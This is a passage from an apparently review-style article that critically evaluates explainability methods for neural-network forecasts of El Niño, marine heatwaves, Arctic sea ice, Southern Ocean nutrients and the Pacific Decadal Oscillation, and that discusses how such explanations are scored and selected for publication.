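Here aₙ(cell) is the cell's contribution to neuron n, wₙ is that neuron's weight in the forecast, and bₙ and c are constants. Positive values mark places that raise the predicted index.

The heat map's values do not add up to the forecast. Suppose one cell contributes +3 to a neuron's input, another contributes −2.5, and the rest contribute nothing. The neuron's output is tanh(0.5), or 0.46, but the heat map gives the two cells 0.995 and −0.987, which sum to about 0.01.

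The map is also less precise about location than its cell size implies. After three rounds of filtering and two of pooling, a cell's value can depend on inputs from an area 145 degrees wide and 65 degrees high. A highlighted cell in the Indian Ocean could therefore partly reflect the western Pacific. Like Grad-CAM, the map cannot separate the influence of surface temperature from that of heat content.

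The best-known heat map explains an 18-month forecast of the 1997/98 El Niño, made from ocean maps of May to July 1996. Ham and colleagues named three main contributors and linked each to published research:

- Extra heat in the southern tropical western Pacific, which fits recharge theory.
- A cool patch in the southwestern Indian Ocean. This favours a negative Indian Ocean Dipole, a state in which the west of that ocean is cool relative to the east. The whole basin then cools, and westerly winds develop over the western Pacific.
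- A cool patch in the northern subtropical Atlantic, which can disturb the North Pacific and, through it, the tropics.

Ham and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether an El Niño would peak in the central or the eastern Pacific. Its forecasts twelve months ahead were right 66.7% of the time, while 95% of random forecasts scored between 12.5% and 62.5%. For each type of event and each ocean basin, the researchers picked the two El Niños with the largest heat map values and treated the anomalies before them as the pattern most favourable to that type of event. This produced two previously unreported precursors of central Pacific events, one in the South Pacific and one in the Indian Ocean. A regression supported both, but each pattern came from only two events, and the researchers called for more work because of the small sample.

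Shin, Ham and colleagues (2022), in *How to utilize deep learning to understand climate dynamics?*, later combined a contribution map with a sensitivity, which they measured by changing the inputs slightly and rerunning the network. The sensitivities showed that the predicted index did not change in proportion to the size of the precursors.

### Saturated units

Gan and colleagues tried to compute gradients for the 2019 network but got no meaningful result. Many of its units were saturated, meaning that their inputs were so large that the tanh function was almost flat. At an input of 3, the slope of tanh is about 0.01. A signal passes through four tanh functions before reaching the output, so if all four were that flat, the gradient would shrink to about a hundred-millionth of its size. Such gradients are correct, but they are little help in identifying what a forecast depends on. The 2019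 heat maps did not have this problem because their formula uses no gradients.

Gan and colleagues inserted new trainable parameters before the tanh functions to bring their inputs back into a manageable range. The gradients recovered and the forecasts improved, but the network they explained was no longer the original one. It may have learned to use different inputs, so its maps can neither confirm nor refute the 2019 heat maps.

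Their measure starts from the total variation of a function, the sum of all its rises and falls. An output that rises by 0.3 and then falls by 0.2 as one input increases has a total variation of 0.5. To apply this to thousands of inputs, Gan and colleagues weight each ocean state by how often it occurs, which reduces the calculation to an average over the data:

importance of input i = average of |∂f/∂xᵢ| over many ocean states

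They call this "practical partial total variation". It is a global measure, the average strength of the forecast's sensitivity without its sign.

For forecasts one month ahead, the important region was the tropical Pacific. At longer leads it spread along the same latitudes into the Indian and Atlantic Oceans, and by 16 months it was scattered over much of the map. Surface temperature mattered most at short leads, especially in the latest month, while heat content became more important at long leads, which agrees with recharge theory.

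The scattering is harder to interpret, because averaging absolute values does not cancel noise. If the gradient at some irrelevant point alternates between +0.1 and −0.1, its average absolute value is 0.1. That is faint compared with a real signal of 1.0 elsewhere. But if the real signal weakens to 0.2 at long lead times, the same noise reaches half the maximum, and a map scaled from 0 to 1 looks as though the network has begun to use the whole ocean.

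The same doubt applies to the spring results. The important area was wider for forecasts of March to June than for forecasts of September to December, yet the March to June forecasts were worse. Gan and colleagues suggest that the spring barrier may be part of how El Niño works, or that the inputs lack the necessary information. The wider area could also simply come from noisier gradients in a network whose inputs contain little useful information.

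To validate the measure, the network was retrained using only the regions that scored above 0.5, and its skill hardly fell. But the published test covers only a lead of one month. At that lead, the tropical Pacific already contains most of the information needed for the forecast because the index changes slowly, so almost any method would have picked that region. Retraining also measures what information a region holds, which may differ from what the original network used. A test at leads of 12 months or more would be more informative, because the claims about other oceans arise at those leads.

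### CTEFNet and eleven El Niños

*Towards Long-Range ENSO Prediction with an Explainable Deep Learning Model* presents CTEFNet, a network that combines convolutional layers with a transformer. Its developers trained it on 18 climate models' simulations of 2015 to 2100 and tested it on data from 1980 to 2021. They computed the gradient of the predicted index with respect to all nine input fields and averaged it over 11 El Niños from 1982 to 2018.

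In the average maps, extra heat in the equatorial western Pacific eleven months before the peak raises the forecast, as recharge theory predicts. By April, eight months before the peak, a warmer eastern Pacific and stronger westerly winds also raise it, which fits the Bjerknes feedback. A cooler North Tropical Atlantic has the same effect. By August, cooling in the eastern Indian Ocean also raises the forecast, and by October the Indian Ocean signal covers the northern and equatorial parts of the basin. The 2025 paper presents the persistence of the Atlantic signal and the spread of the Indian Ocean signal as new insights, and suggests that oceans outside the Pacific may shape the peak of El Niño far more than scientists had recognized.

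A Swin Transformer with comparable forecast skill produced no physically meaningful maps. Its developers attributed this to the design, and the same type of network also had fragmented sensitivities in the convection study. The result still weakens the case for CTEFNet's maps a little, because if researchers compare several skilful networks and keep the one whose maps look right, its agreement with theory comes partly from the selection.

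In October 2026 Chen and colleagues reassessed CTEFNet, focusing on surface temperature and wind stress. They tested whether the average sensitivity at each grid point differed from zero across the 11 events and masked every point that failed at the 5% level. With 11 events, the average must be at least 0.67 times the between-event standard deviation away from zero to pass. They also recomputed the averages leaving out the extreme El Niños of 1982/83, 1997/98 and 2015/16 one at a time, and the main patterns remained.

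Both checks measure how consistently the network responds from one event to the next, not how consistently the ocean does. A perfectly linear network has the same gradient for every input, so every nonzero value would pass the significance test, even a spurious one, and leaving out an event would change nothing. The checks do guard against a map that depends on one unusual winter.

The maps for La Niña were broadly the reverse of those for El Niño. This makes sense if the maps show what would strengthen a La Niña. If they instead show the gradient of the index itself, they would mean that warming the eastern Pacific before a La Niña makes the network forecast a colder winter, which would be a serious fault.

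### What finite perturbations test

Chen and colleagues also changed CTEFNet's inputs by realistic amounts. For each event and each input month, they altered surface temperature and wind stress together in one of three regions: the eastern tropical Pacific, the North Tropical Atlantic or the tropical Indian Ocean. They based the changes on the anomalies observed before that event. In all three regions, the forecast changed by close to the amount estimated from the gradients.

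The estimate could have been badly wrong for a heavily saturated network like the one from 2019. The match means that CTEFNet responds almost linearly to changes of the size that occur in nature, so its gradient maps are a fair summary of its behaviour.

The ocean plays no part in the test, however. Both the gradient and the response come from the same function:

f(x + d) − f(x) ≈ ∇f(x) · d

Suppose a network has learned, from a coincidence in its training data, to use the temperature of a patch of the Southern Ocean to predict El Niño, with a gradient of 0.2. If a researcher warms the patch by 1°C in the input, the forecast rises by 0.2°C, exactly matching the gradient. This would happen even if the real patch had no influence on El Niño.

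Chen and colleagues describe the agreement with known El Niño dynamics as consistency "rather than direct validation", a more cautious reading than the one in the 2025 paper.

In *Deep learning reveals enhanced ENSO predictability under historical anthropogenic forcing*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained networks on 31 climate models and found that El Niño was on average 14% more predictable in simulations of the historical climate than of the preindustrial one. They traced this mainly to El Niño events growing faster as the thermocline became shallower. They did not examine sensitivities, but if the feedbacks change in strength with the climate, a network trained on 2015 to 2100 may have learned sensitivities that differ from those of the Pacific in the 1980s.

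### ResoNet and Integrated Gradients

An earlier network received only surface temperature. Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *ResoNet*, trained 20 versions of it on different random samples of climate simulations and explained their forecasts with Integrated Gradients, using a normal ocean as the baseline. They computed 800 attribution maps, one for each version in each winter from 1982 to 2021, and looked for places where the attributions in ten El Niño winters stood out from the average.

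For forecasts up to a year ahead, most of the highlighted regions were in the tropical Pacific, although the northeastern Pacific also appeared at 12 months. The tropical Indian Ocean stood out at about 15 months, and the South Pacific at 18. Lyu and colleagues took it as a good sign that the highlighted regions generally matched those where the sea surface had been unusual before El Niños.

Some of that match comes from the formula, because Integrated Gradients multiplies each anomaly by an average gradient. If a network had a sensitivity of 0.01 at every point on the globe, its attribution map would be the anomaly map multiplied by 0.01. The two patterns would match perfectly even though the network gave no region more weight than another.

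The study's most original claim is that El Niño and La Niña have different early signals. For forecasts 18 months ahead, the attributions pointed to the South Pacific for El Niño and to the eastern equatorial Pacific for La Niña. When Lyu and colleagues checked the observations, they found that almost all the El Niños followed a cool South Pacific, while the seven La Niñas followed a cool or a warm one about equally often. This confirms that the pattern exists in the record, but not that it will recur, because it was first identified from the same winters.

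### Entropic learning

All the networks so far learned mostly from climate simulations, so their precursors could be errors that the simulations share. Groom, Bassetti and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning* by training only on observations and reanalyses since 1979, which leaves 552 months of data. Each model uses only months close to the same point in the seasonal cycle, so it has at most about 138.

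Entropic learning can work with so little data because it is much simpler than a deep network. It sorts past months into a small number of clusters and learns a weight for each input feature, so that informative features count more when it compares months. Each cluster has separate probabilities for El Niño, La Niña and neutral conditions. To make a forecast, the model finds the cluster that the present month resembles and uses its probabilities. The inputs are surface temperature, wind stress and the change of temperature with depth, compressed into a few hundred patterns that each span 12 months.

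The weights are part of the model, so there is no need to estimate them afterward or choose a baseline. They are still not proof of physical influence, and the weight can be split among correlated features in more than one way.

The best forecasts averaged 50 such models at each lead time, which made them hard to interpret. Groom and colleagues therefore took the models that had predicted correctly and merged their clusters into one model per lead time. The merged models forecast as well as the full set. However, a model that guesses among three outcomes is right about a third of the time, so some models that were right by chance probably contributed to the maps.

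The resulting maps included known precursors at certain lead times, and case studies traced events back to signals outside the tropics and in other oceans. The number of features that carried weight was largest for forecasts that spanned the northern spring. Gan and colleagues, using a very different method, had similarly found that a wider area influenced forecasts of spring months. Entropic learning uses no gradients, so noisy gradients cannot explain its result, but a model might also spread its weights more widely when the evidence is weak.

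### Removing an ocean

A more direct way to test whether other oceans matter is to remove their influence from the forecast. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Tropical basin interactions reduce spring predictability barrier of ENSO*, did this with GL-Geoformer, a transformer that forecasts winds and ocean temperatures at 11 depths throughout the tropics. They set the anomalies in one or both of the other oceans to zero, in the inputs and at every later step of the forecast, and measured how long the forecast's correlation with the observed index stayed above 0.5.

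| Oceans included | Skilful lead, all starting months |
|---|---|
| Pacific, Indian and Atlantic | 17 months |
| Pacific and Indian | 15 months |
| Pacific and Atlantic | 12 months |
| Pacific only | 11 months |

The effect was larger for forecasts that started in spring. Skill lasted about 6 months with the Pacific alone, and adding the Indian Ocean extended it to about 15 months. But including the other oceans made forecasts up to 15% worse in the first few months after a February start.

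This experiment compares the forecasts with what happened, unlike the perturbations of CTEFNet, so it shows that information from other oceans improved the forecasts and didn't just change them. But GL-Geoformer had learned from all three oceans together, and widespread anomalies in the Pacific rarely occur alongside a perfectly normal Indian Ocean. A network trained on the Pacific alone might have learned to make up for some of the loss. The Indian Ocean also responds to El Niño, so its temperatures may help partly because they reflect earlier conditions in the Pacific.

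Zhou and Zhang tried to establish causes by holding one ocean at its observed surface temperatures from 1980 to 2023 and letting GL-Geoformer simulate the rest. The simulated Pacific followed the Indian and Atlantic Oceans with roughly the observed correlations. Climate scientists run the same kind of experiment on physics-based models, where the equations limit how one ocean can affect another. GL-Geoformer learned its connections from statistics, so it would reproduce a correlation whether or not one ocean drives the other. Stronger evidence that the other oceans affect the Pacific comes from a physics-based extension of the recharge oscillator, which also forecasts better when it includes them.

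### Which precursors recur

The table compares what the studies found. For CTEFNet, it lists changes that would raise the forecast. For the 2019 network and ResoNet, it lists signals present before El Niños.

| Region | 2019 network | CTEFNet | ResoNet | GL-Geoformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Pacific, below the surface | Warm, 18 months ahead | Warmer, 11 months ahead | Not an input | Not tested separately |
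| Indian Ocean | Cool southwest, 18 months ahead | Cooler east, 3 to 6 months ahead | Cool, about 15 months ahead | Removal costs 5 months of skill |
| Tropical and subtropical Atlantic | Cool north, 18 months ahead | Cooler north, from 9 months ahead | Not reported | Removal costs 2 months of skill |
| South Pacific | Before central Pacific events, 12 months ahead | Not reported | Cool, 18 months ahead | Under 10% of skill at long leads |

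Heat stored in the tropical Pacific is by far the best-supported explanation. It appears in explanations of the networks that receive subsurface data, and its role agrees with recharge theory, the 1997 adjoint calculation and the steering experiments in the Zebiak–Cane model. Groom and colleagues cite work by Y. Chen and colleagues (2025) that traced much of the 2019 network's skill beyond one year to a single pattern of heat content in the tropical Pacific.

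The Indian Ocean also appears in several networks' explanations, but the signals differ. Cool water in the southwest 18 months before the peak goes with a negative Indian Ocean Dipole, while cool water in the east a few months before the peak goes with a positive one. Both could be right, since the dipole can change sign within a year. But saying that several networks "use the Indian Ocean" combines two different claims, each supported by fewer studies than the total suggests. The Atlantic signal is more consistent in sign, with cooling in the north favouring El Niño, although the lead times differ and ResoNet did not pick it up.

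The South Pacific signals are best treated as hypotheses. The signals from the 2019 network and ResoNet concern different kinds of event and different lead times, and removing the South Pacific from GL-Geoformer made little difference. CTEFNet's account of how the Atlantic and Indian Ocean signals develop through the year is also a hypothesis, because it comes from one trained network.

Agreement with a published mechanism supports an explanation less than it seems to. Researchers have proposed ways for the Indian Ocean, the Atlantic, and the North and South Pacific to influence El Niño, some with opposite signs at different lead times. A region that a network highlighted by accident would therefore have a good chance of matching a published mechanism.

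### How far ten events can go

These studies also share most of their evidence. Nine of the ten El Niños used for the ResoNet maps are among the 11 used for the CTEFNet maps. Twenty versions of ResoNet produced 200 maps of El Niño winters, but the maps cover only ten winters. Climate simulations supply many more events for training, but networks trained on similar simulations can make the same mistakes.

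With so few events, chance patterns are common. If a region's temperature anomaly has no connection with El Niño, the probability that it has the same sign before at least nine of ten events is about 2%. A researcher who checks 50 independent combinations of region and lead time should therefore expect about one such pattern by chance. Global maps at leads of up to 18 months contain many combinations, although neighbouring ones are not independent.

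Lyu and colleagues showed a related problem in their own forecasts. When they chose which versions of ResoNet to average by their scores on the test data, the forecasts stayed skilful up to 26 months ahead instead of 19. They warned that 26 months was too optimistic, because nobody has the test data when making a real forecast. Choosing a network, a mask or a region after looking at the same 40 years can likewise make an explanation look better than it is.

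Researchers could test a precursor more strictly by stating its region, sign and lead time in advance and waiting for new events. The very strong El Niño of 2026 came after the data in all of these studies, so it can serve as one such test. But El Niño occurs only every two to seven years, and ten more events could take decades. For a faster test, researchers could add the proposed South Pacific or Indian Ocean anomalies to a full physics-based climate model, leave the equatorial Pacific unchanged, and see whether an El Niño becomes more likely.

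## Explanations of other ocean and climate forecasts

Researchers have also explained forecasts of marine heatwaves, sea ice, nutrients and slow changes in the North Pacific, at lead times from one day to several years. Some of the drivers they report have been well established for decades, and others are new proposals.

### Marine heatwaves and the wind

A marine heatwave is a period of at least five days in which the sea surface temperature anomaly stays above its 90th percentile. *Improved Forecasts of Global Extreme Marine Heatwaves Through a Physics-guided Data-driven Approach* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) forecasts these events worldwide up to ten days ahead and concludes that wind is the main driver of their short-term changes.

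The system combines two networks. A heat-exchange network receives the starting sea-surface temperature anomaly, along with wind and air temperature for the next ten days. It estimates the heat flows between sea and air from evaporation, direct contact, sunlight and infrared radiation. A temperature network then turns those four flows and the starting anomaly into a forecast. In training, the ten days of weather came from a reanalysis, which reconstructs the weather that actually occurred. In operational forecasts, Pangu-Weather predicts that weather instead, and the errors are about 20% larger.

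Shu and colleagues set one input at a time to zero and measured how much the forecasts changed across all heatwaves, which amounts to occluding a whole variable. Removing the wind changed the forecast sea temperature by up to about 0.3°C, more than removing the air temperature or the starting anomaly. The wind affected evaporation more than it affected the other heat flows.

This makes physical sense, because wind speeds up evaporation and evaporation cools the sea. But the system's design partly determined this result. Information about the wind can reach the temperature network only through the four heat flows, so any other effect of wind, such as stirring up cold water from below, has to appear as heat exchange. The wind also had a considerable effect on the estimated sunlight, which wind does not control, most likely because the network had learned which winds go with clear skies.

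Replacing inputs with zero may also exaggerate the wind's importance. After scaling, zero is each input's average, and the wind enters as an east-west and a north-south component. If the wind blows at 8 m/s from the west on half the days and at 8 m/s from the east on the others, both components average to zero. Removing the wind then gives the model ten days of calm, which may never have happened there, while removing the air temperature only gives it an ordinary temperature.

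The low rank of the starting anomaly is odd, since a warm sea usually stays warm for ten days. The published formula applies the test to the heat-exchange network, so the anomaly may have remained an input to the temperature network. If so, the ranking covers what changes a heatwave from day to day but not the heat already there.

The inputs and the lead time also favour the wind. The system receives ten days of future weather but only one map of the ocean, with nothing from below the surface and no currents, so an explanation of its forecasts cannot rank the importance of currents. Shu and colleagues cite research by Bian and colleagues showing that ocean eddies drive most small heatwaves, those lasting five to ten days, by moving warm water around.

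The central North Pacific heatwave of 2021 allows a check against evidence from outside the network. Heat exchange and horizontal currents together explained only about 30% of the temperature changes. Nishihira and Sugimoto (2024) analyzed measurements from drifting floats, which pointed to a subsurface cause, with less cold water than usual mixing upward. The system still forecast this heatwave well. Shu and colleagues take this as a sign that the temperature network can infer subsurface mixing from surface data. That is possible, but it also means that a good forecast of the event is not evidence that wind drove it.

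So the wind result fairly describes which surface input this system responds to over ten days, but it is unproven as a claim about the ocean. An ocean model could test it with fairly little computation by simulating the same heatwave once with the observed winds and once with winds of typical strength. Giving networks both kinds of predictor would also help, as *Explainable neural nets for disentangling sources of predictability in the North Atlantic* (Colfescu, 2025) does using a large set of climate simulations.

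### Daily sea ice motion

Wind is a much more certain explanation for the motion of Arctic sea ice. In 1982 Thorndike and Colony found that local wind explained up to 70% of the variation in ice motion over short periods. Hoffman, Mazloff and colleagues (2025) could therefore use wind as a partly known answer when testing attribution methods in *Evaluating the Trustworthiness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*. Their convolutional network estimates today's ice velocity on a 25-kilometre grid from today's wind and yesterday's ice velocity and concentration (the share of the surface covered by ice). Because the wind is from the same day, this is closer to a diagnosis than a forecast.

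The network's output had a correlation of about 0.81 with the observed velocity, and a linear regression managed 0.78. With so small a gap, the regression is a useful comparison, because its workings are open to inspection. Hoffman and colleagues compared four measures:

- the variance that each input explains in the regression
- the change in the network's output when one input rises by half a standard deviation at one place
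- permutation importance
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), averaged over 219 target points

Averaged over the map, wind came first in all four, but the spatial patterns differed. In the regression, wind mattered most in the central Arctic and less near coasts, which matches earlier research; near land, the ice presses against itself and follows the wind less freely. Permutation importance showed the opposite pattern, with wind more important in many coastal areas. LRP spread the wind's relevance fairly evenly and ranked it below the previous day's ice velocity at most locations.

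LRP can rank wind second at most locations but first on average because the average covers everything north of 60°N, including land and open water. Ice velocity is zero there, and LRP gives zero inputs no relevance. Suppose that ice covers half the area, that ice velocity scores 0.6 on the ice and 0 elsewhere, and that wind scores 0.4 everywhere. Wind then averages 0.4 and ice velocity 0.3, even though ice velocity scores higher at every point with ice. The agreement between the methods on the average ranking is therefore weaker than it looks, at least for LRP.

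The regional disagreement arises partly because the maps show different things. A permutation map shows where the forecast gets worse when the wind is scrambled everywhere, while an LRP map shows where the wind contributed to forecasts, which may be for ice hundreds of kilometres away. Wind and ice velocity are also strongly correlated, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that LRP does not separate their effects well. They explained only one trained network, after finding that 15 versions trained on different years performed about equally well. However, the tests on artificial temperature maps showed that networks that perform equally well can have different explanations.

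The ranking also depended on how the data were prepared. The researchers removed the seasonal cycle, which accounts for 63% of the variance in ice concentration. When they left it in, LRP gave ice concentration more relevance.

Both the regression and LRP gave weight to wind over land in estimating ice motion offshore. When Hoffman and colleagues changed the wind at the sites of six research stations on land, the network's offshore ice velocities changed, more so for stations close to the ice. Their new proposal is that such maps could help in deciding where to add stations.

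The network uses wind over land. Hoffman and colleagues think the likely explanation is that weather systems are large, so the wind at a coastal station is correlated with the wind over the nearby ice, which the network also receives. A new station would improve the forecasts only if it added information to the winds already available, and a relevance map cannot show whether it would. Retraining the network without the land winds and comparing the errors would give better evidence.

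### Nutrients in the Southern Ocean

The surface of the Southern Ocean is rich in nutrients that plankton leave unused, which limits how much carbon the plankton carry into the deep ocean. In *Long Term Predictability of Southern Ocean Surface Nutrients Using Explainable Neural Networks*, Navarra, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) trained a network to forecast the nutrient level from physical conditions in the ocean. The network had skill for at least four years when driven by data from an Earth system model, GFDL-ESM4, and for one year when driven by observations. It did better than two kinds of linear regression and a forecast of no change.

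Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP all pointed to salinity and the fluxes that change the water's density as important for forecasts on annual time scales. Oceanographers would expect some link of this kind because salt affects the density of near-freezing water more than temperature does, and density controls how easily nutrient-rich deep water mixes with the surface.

Agreement among the three methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because Gradient SHAP is built on Integrated Gradients. The contributions of salinity and density are also hard to separate, because density depends partly on salinity.

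The difference between four years and one may come from gaps and errors in the observations, or from a simulated ocean that is more regular than the real one. If the simulated ocean is more regular, an explanation of the four-year forecasts would mostly describe GFDL-ESM4 rather than the real ocean. Changing the salinity in that model and following the nutrients would at least show whether the explanation is right for the simulated ocean.

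### The Pacific Decadal Oscillation

The Pacific Decadal Oscillation (PDO) is the leading pattern of temperature variation in the North Pacific. In its positive phase, the central and western North Pacific is cool and the water along the eastern edge is warm. A phase can last for years, and its end is hard to predict.

In 2021, three climate scientists at Colorado State University trained small networks on 2,000 simulated years from the climate model CESM2, with greenhouse gases at preindustrial levels. The networks used three maps of heat content in the top 100 metres of the ocean, taken four months apart, to predict whether the PDO would change phase within 30 months. On balanced data, where guessing would be right half the time, the best three of 60 networks averaged 65% accuracy. They correctly classified 74% of the cases with a phase change but only 55% of those without one. The 30-month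 cutoff accounts for some of the errors, because a phase that ends after 29 months and one that ends after 31 look almost the same at the start but get opposite labels.

The researchers compared the LRP results with an existing theory of how the PDO changes phase. In that theory, winds and slow ocean waves build up unusually warm or cold water in the western Pacific, north and south of the equator. An El Niño or La Niña then spreads this water along the equator, and the PDO changes phase. For changes from positive to negative, LRP highlighted the expected region north of the equator 12 to 27 months before the change. The researchers concluded that the networks made correct predictions for the right reasons.

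For changes from negative to positive, the average map matched the theory less well. It highlighted the seas around Indonesia and parts of the Atlantic, not the regions in the theory. The researchers suggested that CESM2 may place the heat too far west, or that averaging had hidden it. When they sorted the maps into clusters, one cluster did include the expected region. Both suggestions are reasonable, but the maps are a weak test of the theory if finding the expected region counts as confirmation and not finding it doesn't count against the theory.

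The conclusion is also limited because the maps cover only correct forecasts, and only the half in which the networks were most confident. If the same warm water appeared just as often before false alarms, it would be a poor precursor, but these maps would not show this.

Two other studies from the period found similar patterns. *Assessing decadal predictability in an Earth-system model using explainable neural networks* (Toms, Barnes and Hurrell, 2021) reported that the ocean patterns that make CESM2 predictable are close to known ones. *Predicting slowdowns in decadal climate warming trends with explainable neural networks* describes a network that also relied on heat away from the equator, in patterns resembling a phase change of the Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation, the Pacific-wide counterpart of the PDO. But both studies used CESM2, so a quirk of that model would appear in all three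 results.

Later studies tested networks trained on climate models against observations. Gordon and Diffenbaugh (2025), in *Identifying a Pattern of Predictable Decadal North Pacific SST Variability*, trained a network on nine climate models to predict North Pacific temperatures one to five years ahead. They identified the pattern it predicted best in the models and found that it also predicted that pattern skilfully when given observations. The pattern was a warming and cooling of the whole basin, centred on the North Pacific Gyre, the loop of currents between Asia and North America, and was distinct from the PDO. In the North Atlantic, Liu, Wang and Kwon (2023), in *Physical Insights From the Multidecadal Prediction of North Atlantic Sea Surface Temperature*, likewise found that networks trained on climate models could predict the timing of observed warm and cold states. Both studies are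 good tests of the forecasts on independent data, but they do not test which precursor produced the skill.

*Human emissions drive recent trends in North Pacific climate variations* (Klavans, DiNezio and colleagues, 2025) challenges the usual view that the PDO arises naturally within the climate system. If the paper is right, recent phase changes had a cause that the 2021 networks could not have learned, because it was absent from their 2,000 years of preindustrial training data.

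### Known drivers and new proposals

| Forecast | Lead time | Method | Claimed driver | Evidence from outside the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine heatwaves | Up to 10 days | Setting inputs to zero | Wind, through evaporation | Heat budget of one event, which points mostly elsewhere |
| Sea ice velocity | 1 day, with same-day wind | Regression, perturbation, permutation, LRP | Wind | Ice and wind observations published in 1982 |
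| Southern Ocean nutrients | 1 to 4 years | Occlusion, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP | Salinity and density fluxes | General ocean physics |
| PDO phase changes | 12 to 27 months | LRP | Heat off the equator in the western Pacific | Earlier theory and simulations |

All four main drivers were known or expected before anyone trained the networks. Only wind over sea ice has strong support from independent observations, which predate the network by four decades. The heatwave, sea ice and PDO studies did not test a driver by changing it in a physical simulation, and the summary of the nutrient study mentions no such test. The El Niño patterns that researchers used to steer the Zebiak–Cane model have been tested more rigorously than anything in the table.

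Less evidence supports the newer proposals. They include using wind over land to predict ice offshore, and Atlantic and Indonesian heat to predict a PDO change. Shu and colleagues also propose that mid-latitude heatwaves respond unusually strongly to heat exchange because of processes below the surface. None of the three proposals has passed a test in a perturbed physical simulation or on independent data. They are best read as leads to follow up, which is how the papers mostly present them.

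New proposals can also seem more credible when they follow familiar results. Hoffman and colleagues first showed that their methods agreed about the wind in general, then turned to the wind over land. The PDO researchers found the heat that theory predicted, then suggested investigating the Atlantic. But a network can respond correctly to one region and wrongly to another, so a map that is right about the western Pacific may still be wrong about the Atlantic.

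### Which maps reach print

The published record probably makes explanations look more physically accurate than they are. This is an inference, since none of these studies measures how many maps researchers discard. Researchers can report a map that matches known physics, but a speckled or baffling map gives them a reason to try another method, baseline or network. If an uninformative map had a 30% chance of highlighting some accepted driver by accident, the chance that at least one of five independent attempts would do so would be 83%.

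There is evidence for one of these steps. *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence* (O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues of people who use explanation methods in various fields. Of those interviewed, 84% had run into disagreements between methods in their daily work. In 86% of the answers to an online study, people either settled such disagreements arbitrarily, such as by picking a favourite method or result, or did not know what to do. The study was not specific to climate research, and picking a favourite method differs from picking the most plausible map.

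Some explanations were almost certain to look plausible. *Deep Learning-Based Statistical Downscaling of Sea Surface Temperature* (2026) describes networks that add fine detail to coarse temperature maps, and applies SHAP to the marine heatwave off Western Australia in February 2011. In the resulting map, warm water in the input raised the temperature in the output. The paper calls this interpretation "physically meaningful", which is true, but any network that did the job passably would have produced a similar map.

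Researchers do sometimes publish explanations that are inconsistent or unexpected. Hoffman and colleagues published maps that contradict each other, and the PDO study included the case where the expected region was missing. In another study, networks that related surface temperature patterns to the Earth's radiation balance gave geographical dependencies that conflict with the equations scientists commonly use. Any bias against publishing such results is therefore a matter of degree, and measuring it would require researchers to report every method and network they tried.

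## Judging an explanation without a reference

For most real forecasts, researchers have no adjoint, known equations or simulation they can control to check an explanation against. Instead, they judge the explanation by its general properties, how it responds when they scramble the network, whether it agrees with other methods, or whether it makes sense to an expert. Each of these checks can catch some bad explanations but miss others.

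### Five properties and their scores

Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024), in *Finding the right XAI method*, applied a general scheme for scoring explanations to climate science. They trained two networks, one fully connected and one with a single convolutional layer, to recognize the decade an annual temperature map came from. The maps came from 40 simulations of 1920 to 2080. An earlier study of the same task had used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and found that the North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia mattered most.

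The explanation methods did not agree with each other. For the year 2068, Deep SHAP and the basic LRP rule gave opposite signs to parts of the North Atlantic, where a patch of ocean cools while the rest of the world warms. Bommer and colleagues therefore scored each method on five properties, averaging over 50 maps, and compared the result with the score of a random map. For scores where zero is best, the comparison is

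skill = 1 − (score of the method / score of the random map)

A skill of 0 is no better than the random map, and 1 is perfect. They used two formulas for each property, and the table describes the formulas used to compare the two networks.

| Property | How the score works | Which methods did well |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Add slight noise to the input and find the largest change in the map per unit of change in the input | Fully connected: all similar, about 0.9. Convolutional: a combination of LRP rules |
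| Faithfulness | Replace the highest-ranked grid points, up to half of the map, and count how often the predicted decade stays the same | Input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, basic LRP |
| Complexity | Measure how strongly the map concentrates its values in a few grid points | Attribution methods, slightly |
| Localisation | Count how many of the highest-ranked points lie in a region chosen in advance, here the North Atlantic | All low. Fully connected: alpha-1-beta-0. Convolutional: FusionGrad |
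| Randomisation | Disturb the network's weights layer by layer and measure how similar the map stays | Gradient, SmoothGrad, NoiseGrad, FusionGrad |

NoiseGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the network's weights, and FusionGrad adds noise to both the weights and the input.

The three most faithful methods are closely related, so their similar scores are expected. Sensitivity methods scored lower on faithfulness, and some scored worse than the random map on the second formula. As in the artificial temperature benchmark, this is mostly because the score measures contributions, which gradient maps are not designed to show.

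The combination of LRP rules that ranked first on the circles and squares was less faithful here, although it gave the most robust maps for the convolutional network. Bommer and colleagues conclude that researchers should first decide which properties their task requires and then score several methods. For their own fully connected network, they would choose basic LRP, and they suggest adding a sensitivity method such as SmoothGrad.

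### What the scores reward

A map that is useless as an explanation can score very well on a single property. A method that returned the same map for every input would be perfectly robust. A map with a single bright grid point would be almost perfectly concise, and one that highlighted only the North Atlantic would have perfect localisation. A method that generated new random noise each time would pass the randomisation test, because no two of its maps would be alike. It is harder for a useless map to score well on faithfulness, but that score depends on what replaces the values removed from the input.

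The scaling also affects how large the gaps between methods appear. In the study's preprint, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) divided the best robustness score by each method's score. On one of the two formulas, alpha-1-beta-0 then scored 0.91 and the plain gradient 0.50. The published version's skill formula converts the same results to about 0.94 and 0.90. NoiseGrad and FusionGrad scored close to the random map in the preprint but level with the other methods in the published version, probably because the researchers had changed the noise settings.

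Even the random map is not a reliable lower bound for scores. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) applied the same five categories to networks that classify satellite images. A random baseline beat every real method on two of the three datasets, as measured by a robustness score that Bommer and colleagues had also used.

Later work has used parts of the scheme more often than the whole ranking. Sarpong and Commey's reporting checklist includes a similar minimum of a randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, along with any known weaknesses of the method that could apply. This is a sensible use of the scores because a bad result is a reason to investigate, whereas a ranking depends on how much weight each property gets.

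### Scrambling the network

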